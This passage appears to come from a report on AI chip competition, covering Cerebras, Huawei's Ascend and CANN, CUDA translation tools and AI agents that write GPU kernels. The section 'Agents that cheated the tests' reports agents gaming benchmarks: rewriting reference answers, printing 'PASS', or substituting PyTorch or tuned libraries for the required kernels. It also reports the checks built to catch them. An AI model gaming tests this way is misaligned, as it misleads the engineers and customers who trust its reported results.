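### Cerebras

Chipmakers normally print dozens of chips on a silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras, also based in California, leaves the wafer whole and adds wiring across the gaps between the chips to make a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres with 900,000 cores. Every wafer has some defects, which would ruin a normal chip of that size, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

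The wafer's great advantage is how fast it reads weights. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read Llama 3 70B's 140 gigabytes of weights for each token, and one user gets at most 57 tokens a second. Splitting the model between eight B200s raises the limit to about 460, not counting the time they spend exchanging results. Cerebras spreads the model's layers over four wafers, and each token passes through them in turn. Reading all the weights this way takes about 7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens a second.

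Actual speeds are far lower. Cerebras's service ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 450 tokens a second in August 2024. Two months later, better kernels and a small model that predicted several tokens ahead had raised this to 2,100. Once memory is no longer the limit, other delays limit speed, such as moving results across the wafer and finishing one layer before starting the next. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) says the wafer has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 but delivers answers up to 15 times as fast as leading GPU systems. The wafer also contains about 29 times as much silicon as a B200.

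Its weakness is memory capacity. The 43-gigabyte cache that Patel and Singh calculated for one long conversation with Llama 3 70B would nearly fill a wafer's memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need 23 wafers just to store the weights.

Cerebras first sold its machines for training and scientific computing, and its founders admit in the prospectus that these "struggled to find a home". Revenue rose from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025, but most of it came from Abu Dhabi. The technology group G42 accounted for 85% of sales in 2024, and G42 and MBZUAI, a related university, together accounted for 86% in 2025.

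A contract with OpenAI, signed in December 2025, changed Cerebras's prospects. OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras's revenue that year. It can add another 1.25 gigawatts, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest. In return, Cerebras accepted limits on selling to certain of OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers late.

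Before listing its shares, Cerebras had raised $2.85 billion in equity and $1.85 billion in debt, according to Pipeline Road (2026). It had withdrawn an earlier attempt to list in 2025. In May 2026 it sold shares at $185 each. They closed at $311.07 on 14 May, their first day of trading in New York, which valued the company at $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026). That was about 130 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were paying for the OpenAI contract and any business that might follow it.

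By November Cerebras had also signed deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras's orders rose only from $25 billion to $26 billion in the third quarter, which suggests that the other deals are small, though the Microsoft deal probably came too late to count because Cerebras signed it about two weeks after the quarter ended. OpenAI's contract still makes up most of the total, so Cerebras has largely replaced its dependence on Abu Dhabi with dependence on OpenAI.

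In July 2026 Cerebras and AMD agreed to split inference between their machines. AMD's Helios racks will process the prompt (prefill), and Cerebras's wafers will generate the answer (decode). Cerebras planned to install the racks in its own data centres and offer the service through its cloud by the end of the year. The deal makes sense for both companies because prefill depends on arithmetic and leaves most of the wafer's costly memory bandwidth unused, while AMD has no fast decode chip to compete with Nvidia's Groq racks.

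AMD (2026) says the combination will produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras wafers doing both jobs. The figure comes from the two companies' modelling and is not a comparison with Nvidia's system. It is therefore better evidence that wafers are inefficient at prefill than that AMD and Cerebras can beat Nvidia.

Cerebras made a similar agreement with Amazon in March 2026, with Trainium processing the prompts. Amazon has since also become a competitor to Cerebras with the Trainium3SR, as it did to Habana with the first Trainium.

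### Why speed per user created an opening

Fast decode is hard to provide with GPUs at any price. An operator can speed up a GPU's answers by serving fewer people at once, but only until reading the weights becomes the limit. Adding GPUs raises that limit, but the GPUs then spend more time exchanging results. Some customers will pay for speeds beyond that limit. A coding agent that writes 50,000 tokens for a task takes almost 17 minutes at 50 tokens a second, and 50 seconds at 1,000.

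Training offers no such opening, because arithmetic usually limits its speed more than memory bandwidth does. No user is waiting for the next word, so buyers look for the most training for their money. Training also needs several times as much memory per weight as inference, and on-chip designs have little memory. Cerebras says many customers have trained models more than ten times faster than on GPUs of the same generation, but years of selling training machines brought it few large customers.

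The software barrier is also much lower in inference. A company that trains models on a new chip has to move its own code, but a customer of Groq's or Cerebras's cloud only sends and receives text. The supplier's engineers have already adapted the model, so switching may take only a few changed lines of code. VentureBeat reports that even OpenAI, which brought its own models, had the first one running on Cerebras about 35 days after announcing the partnership.

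Graphcore failed as much because of its market as because of its memory. Its 2020 chip could hold almost four times as much data as Groq's, so it could have stored a large model on far fewer chips, though nobody showed whether it could have generated tokens as fast. But Graphcore mostly sold hardware to people who trained models, and it was short of money by the time demand for fast inference surged.

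### Whether a sale counts as a challenge

A start-up challenges the dominant platform if it gives customers another supplier or forces Nvidia to lower its prices. Groq's agreement with Nvidia did neither. It paid Groq's investors very well, at a reported price equal to about 17 days of Nvidia's current data-centre sales, but customers who want racks of Groq's latest chips now buy them from Nvidia.

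Groq's design was a technical success that changed what Nvidia sells. Nvidia had relied on GPUs for decode, but it was willing to pay $20 billion for a different design. Customers get faster inference sooner than Groq could probably have supplied it alone, but they also become more dependent on Nvidia.

A sale to a smaller competitor, by contrast, can strengthen an alternative. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, a Toronto start-up that had raised $219 million, and completed the purchase on 17 November. The price is about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Taalas goes further than the other three companies by building one model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip does not have to fetch them. Its first chip runs a small Llama model at a reported 17,000 tokens a second. But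 each new model needs a new chip, and companies now replace their leading models every few months.

AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, much as Nvidia has done with Groq's. The prospect of such sales may attract more money to chip start-ups, but it also encourages them to design chips that work beside a GPU instead of replacing it.

Cerebras is the only one of these companies that still sells its own accelerators at scale as an independent business. It expects revenue of up to $960 million in 2026, excluding some accounting adjustments, and plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027 (Cerebras, 2026). Tripling $960 million would bring in nearly $3 billion, about what Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in every two and a half days.

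## Huawei's Ascend chips in a protected market

AMD, Intel and the start-ups had to win over customers who could also buy from Nvidia. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, has faced much less competition from Nvidia because the US and Chinese governments have between them kept most of Nvidia's chips out of China. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

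### How two governments kept Nvidia out

In October 2022 the US banned exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. The ban covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company designed versions for China with slower links. A year later the US dropped the link-speed test, which banned those versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20. It relented that summer, but Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

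Much the same happened with the faster H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US began to consider H200 exports case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Beijing let few of the chips in. The US export official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Deliveries under Chinese import licences began in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

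By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October, or fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the 600,000 estimate is too high.

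On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said the company had stopped its US-approved shipments of AI chips to China. Its forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The lost sales were about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but two years earlier China had supplied 13% of its total revenue.

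Huawei's prices and performance had little to do with this. Several large Chinese internet companies each bought about 10,000 H200s when they could get them, although the chip was two years old and Chinese alternatives were available.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US does not let Nvidia sell to China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts these rentals. Data centres anywhere now need a licence to use advanced US chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

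### Weaker chips in larger clusters

Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in 2019. The chip's peak 16-bit speed was about twice that of Nvidia's V100. In September 2020 US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, whose technology is several years behind. The 910C of 2025 joins two processors in one package to reach about four fifths of the H100's 16-bit speed.

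The current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. Huawei says the 950DT does one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. Nvidia's Rubin does more than 17 times as many operations a second and reads over five times as much data.

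Huawei plans to release the 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei has promised to double computing power with each generation, but that would still leave the 960 far behind Nvidia's Rubin.

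To make up for this, Huawei connects many more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, could do 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, two thirds more than Nvidia's 72-chip rack at the time. But it used about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack. For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei's system needed 2.3 times as much power.

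The extra electricity is not very expensive. Nvidia's racks would use about 240 kilowatts to match the CloudMatrix's speed, so Huawei's customer pays for another 320 kilowatts. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $220,000 a year, less than 3% of the system's reported price of about $8 million. The power matters more if an operator has a limited grid connection, because it could run less than half as much computing on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's.

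Huawei's newer systems are much larger. The Atlas 950 SuperPod has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and matches about six and a half of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in peak 8-bit speed. Huawei will soon let customers link up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. By peak 8-bit speed, those chips equal about 80,000 H100s, a quarter of what Amazon had running for Anthropic in October 2025.

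### CANN and a field study of its faults

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, the Compute Architecture for Neural Networks. It includes a compiler, a library of kernels and a communication library that does the job of Nvidia's NCCL. A plug-in lets PyTorch use CANN's kernels, and another, vLLM-Ascend, does the same for the serving program vLLM. CANN cannot run CUDA kernels, so developers have to write new ones for Ascend's separate matrix and vector units.

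Yu (2026) describes using this software in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded 20 other language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. The other also accepted images, and its weights took up 540 gigabytes, more than half of the machine's memory.

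Yu needed twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend to get the two models running correctly. Several concerned how the larger model was spread across the machine. The software could split each layer between at most eight chips, so Yu put the early layers on eight chips and the later layers on the other eight. Huawei's standard text-only set-up did not divide a model this way, and the code for doing so contained mistakes. At the boundary between the two groups, the software merged several streams of intermediate results into one and then copied it back into all of them, which made the model's output wrong without causing a crash.

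Other faults appeared only under heavy use. Kernels sometimes tried to access memory outside the valid range, which stopped the whole service, and the error codes did not show why. Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. At six, total output was lower and the speed of each stream had dropped roughly fivefold. Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up processing across several chips, because they did not support images.

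Yu blames an immature compiler and kernel library and, as at AMD, too little testing of features in combination.

Operators also have to redo the patches, adjust the settings and check the answers again with each new version, because vLLM-Ascend replaces large parts of vLLM and lags behind it. This burden is heaviest for small customers, who have few chips to spread the work over.

The study covers one machine, one series of software versions and two models that use some of the least-tested features. Simpler models would probably cause less trouble, and later versions may have fixed several of the faults. Yu did not run the same work on Nvidia chips, so the study cannot show how much of the low output Ascend caused. Yu concludes that engineering costs more than hardware on this platform, but gives no figures for either. Both models eventually worked, and the one that accepted images scored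 at least as well as a reference version on standard tests.

### Moore Threads and the imitation of CUDA

Moore Threads, a Beijing company founded in 2020 by a former Nvidia vice president, makes GPUs with a programming system called MUSA that closely imitates CUDA. Its approach differs from Huawei's in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) analysed 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp. Moore Threads contributed mostly short files that substitute MUSA's functions for CUDA's when a developer compiles the program. This lets Moore Threads' chips use code that other people write for Nvidia's, and they usually benefit when somebody improves that code.

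Huawei's chips use a separate section of llama.cpp written for CANN. That section has had about 130 accepted changes, compared with about 800 for the CUDA section. Huawei and its users have to add each new feature themselves, but Huawei can design its chips without copying Nvidia's. Moore Threads, by contrast, has to follow Nvidia's changes, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia's memory sizes may run slowly on Moore Threads chips.

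The choice probably reflects each company's bargaining power. Moore Threads had revenue of only 438 million yuan (about $60 million) in 2024, so it could hardly expect developers to learn a new system. Huawei could, because its customers had few alternatives. The CANN version accounts for 6.3% of llama.cpp's downloads, slightly more than AMD's 5.5% but far below CUDA's 24.3%. Download counts are a rough measure, since people and automated systems may download a program repeatedly, but they suggest that some developers outside Huawei use CANN.

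### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times.

One bottleneck is SMIC's manufacturing. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of the Ascend processors produced were usable.

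The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US, and since December 2024 US rules have barred them from selling it to China. The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first accelerator to use memory it designed itself, but Huawei has revealed little about how much of that memory it can produce. If memory ran short, a better yield at SMIC would not let Huawei build more accelerators.

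The November rule may tighten Huawei's supply further. Foreign chip factories must already presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer falls under US controls, and Morrison Foerster explains that they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. This makes it harder for Huawei to obtain processors from TSMC through another company, as it reportedly did before 2025.

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates vary widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei was planning for up to 1 million processors in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026. Each 910C uses two processors, so the 2026 plan would yield 800,000 of them, with about as much computing power as 630,000 H100s. Actual output may differ from this year-old plan, but the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter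 of 2026 alone had about three times the computing power Huawei planned for the whole year.

### Whether the software could compete abroad

The protected market has given Huawei a large number of skilled engineers who have to make its software work, an advantage AMD long lacked. When DeepSeek's engineers fix a fault in CANN, other customers can benefit, much as Anthropic's work on Trainium helped Amazon. Huawei also has competitors inside China, including Cambricon, Moore Threads, Alibaba and Baidu, so it cannot neglect its software entirely.

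China's open models could help Huawei abroad too. Lee and colleagues count 36 model designs from Chinese companies in llama.cpp and 18 from large American technology companies. If Chinese developers tune their open models for Ascend before release, foreign customers who only want to run them would have little code to move.

The evidence on training is less encouraging for Huawei. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run them, so the researchers whose code others copy use CANN less. It also counts against Huawei that Yu, a researcher in China, still needed twelve patches to run versions of a Chinese model nearly four years after the first US controls. Google's history suggests another difficulty. Its software suited its own engineers for years but served outside PyTorch users poorly until 2026.

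Foreign customers also have a legal reason to hesitate. The US warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips, even outside China, could breach its export rules. A company that depends on American technology would take a serious risk by using a chip that is slower and hard to obtain.

But US law could also bring Huawei foreign customers. Under the November rule, Nvidia needs licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to companies with US headquarters. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News, though Kress expects demand elsewhere to make up for the loss. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

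Huawei could fill little of that gap for now because it has few chips to spare. Sales to countries that cannot easily buy from Nvidia would also be weak evidence of CANN's quality, since those customers, like many in China, would be choosing Ascend because Nvidia's chips are hard to get. A large order from a company that was free to buy Nvidia's chips would be much better evidence.

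## Software that runs on more than one maker's chips

A company that is free to buy Nvidia's chips will compare the savings from another maker's chips with the cost of moving its software. Four kinds of tools reduce that cost: translators for existing CUDA code, frameworks that handle chip-specific details for the programmer, languages whose kernels run on several makers' chips, and AI agents that write and tune kernels. So far, these tools have generally been better at making code run than at making it run fast.

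### Translating CUDA code

HIP, AMD's dialect of C++, closely imitates CUDA. A conversion tool called HIPIFY replaces the names of CUDA's functions with HIP's, so that cudaMalloc, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes hipMalloc. An engineer then has to rewrite any passages in Nvidia's own low-level instructions and find substitutes for libraries that AMD lacks before compiling the program for either maker's chips. Even then, a kernel written for threads that run in groups of 32 could add up only half the numbers in each group on an AMD chip with groups of 64, without producing an error message. Phoronix's *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm* warned in early 2024 that conversion was still not an instant or guaranteed solution, especially for anyone who wanted the best speed.

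ZLUDA works on finished programs without their source code. Nvidia's compiler normally stores kernels in an intermediate form, which Nvidia's driver turns into the chip's instructions. The user puts ZLUDA's files beside the program, which loads them in place of Nvidia's driver. ZLUDA then translates the kernels for an AMD chip. According to Phoronix, many programs ran this way in 2024 without changes.

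ZLUDA's developer, Andrzej Janik, has struggled to keep it funded. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that he began in 2020 with Intel's chips and that AMD started funding the work around 2022. AMD withdrew in 2024 and made him rebuild the code it had paid for. An unnamed second sponsor has since withdrawn too, so ZLUDA is now a weekend project. Version 6 adds support for physics effects in old games. ZLUDA's *Quick start* warns that the current version "will likely not work with your application yet".

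Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit also restricts this approach. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) forbids users to decompile or reverse-engineer the toolkit's output in order to translate it for another maker's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found the clause in the files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, but not in 11.4 or 11.5. The clause covers compiled output, so it threatens ZLUDA's method but apparently not developers who convert source code with HIP.

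Another clause, which may matter more to businesses, allows developers to use the toolkit only for applications that will run on Nvidia GPUs. On a strict reading, a company that compiled its product with Nvidia's tools and sold it to ZLUDA users would break the agreement. Nvidia can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and few AI companies could do without CUDA altogether, so the clauses could deter large companies even if a court would read them narrowly.

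Correct translated code may still run slowly, because it keeps a structure chosen for Nvidia's chips. *HIPKITTENS* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) measured one example. In most of the fastest Nvidia kernels, some groups of threads only fetch data while others only calculate. Every thread needs registers, the small, very fast storage for the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's recent chips can move registers from the fetching threads to the calculating ones. AMD's chips divide the registers equally among all the groups, so the fetching threads occupy registers that could have held results, and the kernel has to use smaller tiles.

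The table shows how fast four kernels multiplied matrices of 8,192 rows and columns on AMD's MI355X, in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Groups that only fetch | Other groups | Results per tile | Trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 128 × 256 | 893 |
| 4 | 12 | 192 × 256 | 1,278 |
| 0 | 8 | 192 × 256 | 1,281 |
| 0 | 8 | 256 × 256 | 1,610 |

The kernels that follow Nvidia's pattern are 21% and 45% slower than the best one. The two patterns are equally fast when their tiles are the same size, so most of the loss comes from using smaller tiles. Nvidia's CUTLASS reached 1,570 on a B200 using this fetching pattern, so it works well on the chip it was designed for. A translator that replaces names or instructions one at a time would not redesign the kernel this way.

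In *HPCTransCompile*, Lv, Dai and colleagues (2025) created matching examples of fast CUDA code and fast code for ordinary processors. They described each calculation once and had a compiler called TVM search separately for a fast version on each kind of chip, rather than translating one version into the other. Each search used 200 timed trials. Language models trained on these pairs produced processor code with an average speed-up 43.8% higher than before.

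### Frameworks that hide the chip

Most researchers never handle a kernel, because PyTorch chooses one for them. PyTorch contains a great deal of CUDA code, which its developers convert with HIP to make a version for AMD's chips. As PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021) explains, that version deliberately keeps the existing CUDA commands. A program that asks for a "cuda" device gets the AMD GPU, and most models need few changes or none. (The study of Hugging Face pages that treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware may therefore have counted some AMD users.)

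Writing a model in a framework such as PyTorch saves labour because AMD's and PyTorch's engineers do the conversion once for everybody. It doesn't help with hand-written CUDA kernels, and the model can run only as fast as the framework's kernels allow. Hu and colleagues tested the backward pass of attention, a step in training Llama models, on AMD's MI355X. PyTorch's kernel reached 24% of the best available speed, and the one in AMD's own library reached 30%. A customer who checked only that the training ran correctly could miss a fourfold loss of speed in that step.

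Serving programs have the same difficulty. Shan and colleagues note that vLLM's developers have documented seven ways to run attention on AMD's chips, and that the developers' latest work on AMD support raised output by 1.2 to 4.4 times. The user's model code stays the same, but someone has to know which of the seven to choose.

### Triton and SYCL

Triton, a language OpenAI released in 2021, lets a programmer write one kernel for several makers' chips. The programmer describes in Python what should happen to one tile of data. The compiler then divides the tile among threads, assigns registers and schedules data fetches, all of which a CUDA programmer would plan by hand. The programmer still picks the tile size, usually by timing several. PyTorch's compiler also generates Triton kernels automatically, so people can use Triton without writing any themselves.

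Each kind of chip needs its own version of the Triton compiler, and in late 2025 the AMD version was often poor. Hu and colleagues' kernels for AMD's chips multiplied 16-bit matrices 1.3 to 3.0 times as fast as Triton's. Their kernels for the forward pass of attention, which both training and inference use, were 1.2 to 4.5 times as fast as Triton's.

One reason is that compilers control the registers. On AMD's chips, half of a processing unit's registers are meant mainly for accumulating results. The matrix circuits can also take inputs from them, but AMD's C++ compiler copies the numbers to the other half first. When Hu and colleagues bypassed the compiler and assigned the registers themselves, a training kernel went from 855 to 1,024 trillion operations a second, slightly faster than the version AMD's engineers had written in the chip's own instructions. Triton gives the programmer even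 less control over registers than C++ does.

Poor use of caches also slows kernels. The MI355X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache, and the hardware assigns tiles to them in turn. Neighbouring tiles need much of the same data but go to different chips, so several chips fetch the same numbers. In one large multiplication, the nearest cache held the data for only 36% of requests. Rearranging the tiles so that each chip worked on a compact block raised this to 78% and made the kernel 19% faster. Rearranging them for the nearest cache alone gave less than half of that speedup, because the chips then shared less data in the next, larger cache.

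Hu and colleagues packaged these methods as HipKittens, a set of C++ building blocks. Programmers work with tiles much as they do in ThunderKittens, an earlier set for Nvidia's chips, but the underlying code is different. One 8-bit matrix kernel, with a main loop of 48 lines, reached 97% of the speed of a 183-line version. To test the kernels in practice, the researchers trained two small language models, which matched the quality of models trained with the usual software.

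HipKittens is good evidence that programmers can use the same concepts on both makers' chips, but weaker evidence that the same kernel can be fast on both. AMD employees helped write the paper, and its comparison used a trial version of AMD's software. The gap may be smaller now, because AMD and OpenAI have been working together to improve Triton and related compilers.

SYCL is the open C++ standard on which Intel built oneAPI. It keeps the code for the processor and the accelerator in a single program, and compilers exist for Intel's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. As with OpenCL, speed on each chip depends on the quality of that chip's compiler and libraries. SYCL's use seems to depend heavily on Intel. In llama.cpp, Lee and colleagues found about 280 accepted changes to the SYCL code, which they count as Intel's, roughly a third as many as for CUDA. Versions for Intel's chips made up 4.5% of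 downloads. These figures measure effort and demand, not speed. By March 2026, llama.cpp had 17 separate sections for different kinds of hardware, which suggests that its developers do not rely on one portable language.

### Agents that write kernels

An AI agent can write a kernel, compile it, check its output against a reference, time it and try again. Language models were poor at writing kernels at first. *KernelBench* (2025) gave several models one attempt at each task, and on average they beat PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

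AI models write correct kernels much more often when they can test their code repeatedly. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on writing Triton versions of 210 operations on an Nvidia A100, with up to 30 minutes for each. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 41% right in a single attempt and 87% when it worked as an agent in Claude Code. However, the agent's correct kernels averaged 78% of the speed of the existing ones, and about half the speed of those in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. An agent designed for kernel work and using the same model solved slightly fewer tasks, but its kernels were nearly as fast as the existing ones overall, and 1.6 times as fast on operations from vLLM.

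Specialised agents used about 5 million tokens for each operation they solved. The whole study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, so at its average price per token, each working kernel cost about $7. Zang and colleagues describe this token use as costly, but a human expert would cost more than $7 within minutes.

Speed claims for these kernels need careful checking. In the standard KernelBench test, GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to be 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) repeated the comparison with stricter correctness tests and let PyTorch use TF32, a faster number format that Nvidia's chips support. GPT-5.5's kernels were then only 0.88 times as fast as PyTorch, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch.

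In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's engineers tested how well AI agents write the kernels that the company's own services run. They took 30 operations from records of more than 10,000 accelerators and weighted each by its share of running time. One attention operation accounted for 36% of the total. They used the roofline model to calculate the fastest the hardware could run each task. The best of six agents reached 10.7% of that limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used.

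Yang and colleagues then gave an agent 298 files of example kernels, 244 documents on optimisation and a routine for starting over when it got stuck. In a smaller follow-up test, these additions raised one strong model's score from 28% to 42% of the hardware limit, and its kernels beat Alibaba's hand-tuned versions of two attention operations. The model could already write code, so it had probably lacked knowledge of the hardware.

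Agents have more trouble writing code for chips other than Nvidia's. Zang and colleagues ran 110 of their operations on six makers' hardware, including that of the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX. An agent called AutoKernel got 87% right on Nvidia's chip and 25% on Iluvatar's, although it used Triton for both. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 turned PyTorch operations into HIP code for AMD's chips, the code compiled 75.5% of the time but was correct only 24.0% of the time. When GPT-5 only had to improve a working HIP kernel, 87% of its versions were correct.

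The shortage of AMD code for models to learn from seems to explain part of this. After training on a large collection of AMD kernels, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, got 34.0% of the PyTorch conversions right, more than GPT-5 or any other leading model in the test. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the models in these tests, so current agents probably do better.

AMD's agent, GEAK, at first wrote only Triton kernels. *Geak* (2025) describes testing it partly on kernels that expert engineers had written for AMD's chips, and calculating its speed-up only from attempts that passed every test. GEAK now also writes HIP, and AMD uses it with a second program, Hyperloom. Hyperloom finds the slowest kernels in a running service and keeps a replacement only if the whole service gets faster. Shan and colleagues report that one rewritten matrix kernel made a model on the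 MI355X about 21.8% faster end to end. If the old kernel had taken half of the running time, the new one would have to be about 1.6 times as fast to produce that gain. But GEAK's gains stopped at around 10% for the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models.

### Agents that cheated the tests

An agent that works towards a test score may raise it without writing a better kernel. AMD added a setting to GEAK that discards any changes an agent makes to the test files, because an agent could otherwise pass by rewriting the reference answer. Another AMD tool looks for code that just prints "PASS", and for supposedly new kernels that call a library AMD's engineers have already tuned.

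Zang and colleagues ran each program, replaced its kernel with one that did nothing, and ran it again. If the answer was the same, the kernel had not produced it. This and their other checks caught 43 submissions that took shortcuts. In Alibaba's test, the model Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness checks, but it used the required kernel language in only 43.8% of cases and often used PyTorch instead.

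Such a shortcut gives the right answer, so a customer might not mind. But it adds no kernels to a platform, and it would be slow on a chip for which PyTorch has no good kernel.

### Anthropic's weekend on AMD's chips

The best-known success is at Anthropic, whose chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said in July 2026 that one engineer had connected a rack of AMD's MI355X chips to Claude, told Claude to get the machine working and left for the weekend. The speed of Anthropic's leading model kept "going up and up and up", according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

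Brown's story shows that an agent can do much of the work of moving a large, private system to another maker's chips, but a rising graph does not show how close the result came to the speed of Nvidia's chips. Anthropic was also unusually well prepared, because its software already ran on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Both companies had reasons to publicise the result, as they had just announced Anthropic's order for up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's next chips, and AMD had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But Anthropic is unlikely to have placed that order if it expected its software to run badly on the chips.

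### Whether agents make CUDA's advantage obsolete

Shan and colleagues provide much of the evidence on both sides of this dispute. They argue, partly from their own experience, that agents reduce the value of Nvidia's larger engineering staff. Around the day new models were released, a team of two or three people at SemiAnalysis used agents to fix several faults in public serving software that kept the models from running properly. Some of these faults affected AMD's chips. Shan and colleagues say a team that size could not have done this three to six months earlier. They also think AMD is well placed because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent can read and change them. AMD and Anthropic plan to spend several years using Claude to improve ROCm.

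Agents would narrow the gap even if Nvidia used them too. Suppose two chipmakers each need $1 billion of software work a year, and one sells 5 million chips while the other sells 500,000. The work costs the larger company $200 per chip and the smaller one $2,000. If agents cut the bill by 80% for both, the costs fall to $40 and $400, and the smaller company's disadvantage shrinks from $1,800 per chip to $360. AMD also has more to gain from each kernel, because some of its kernels were running at less than a third of the possible speed, while agents have found it hard to match Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

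For now, however, agents probably help more with CUDA than with AMD's software, because they were trained on far more CUDA code than any other kind of GPU code. Qwen3-8B's improvement suggests that AMD can narrow this gap by publishing more examples.

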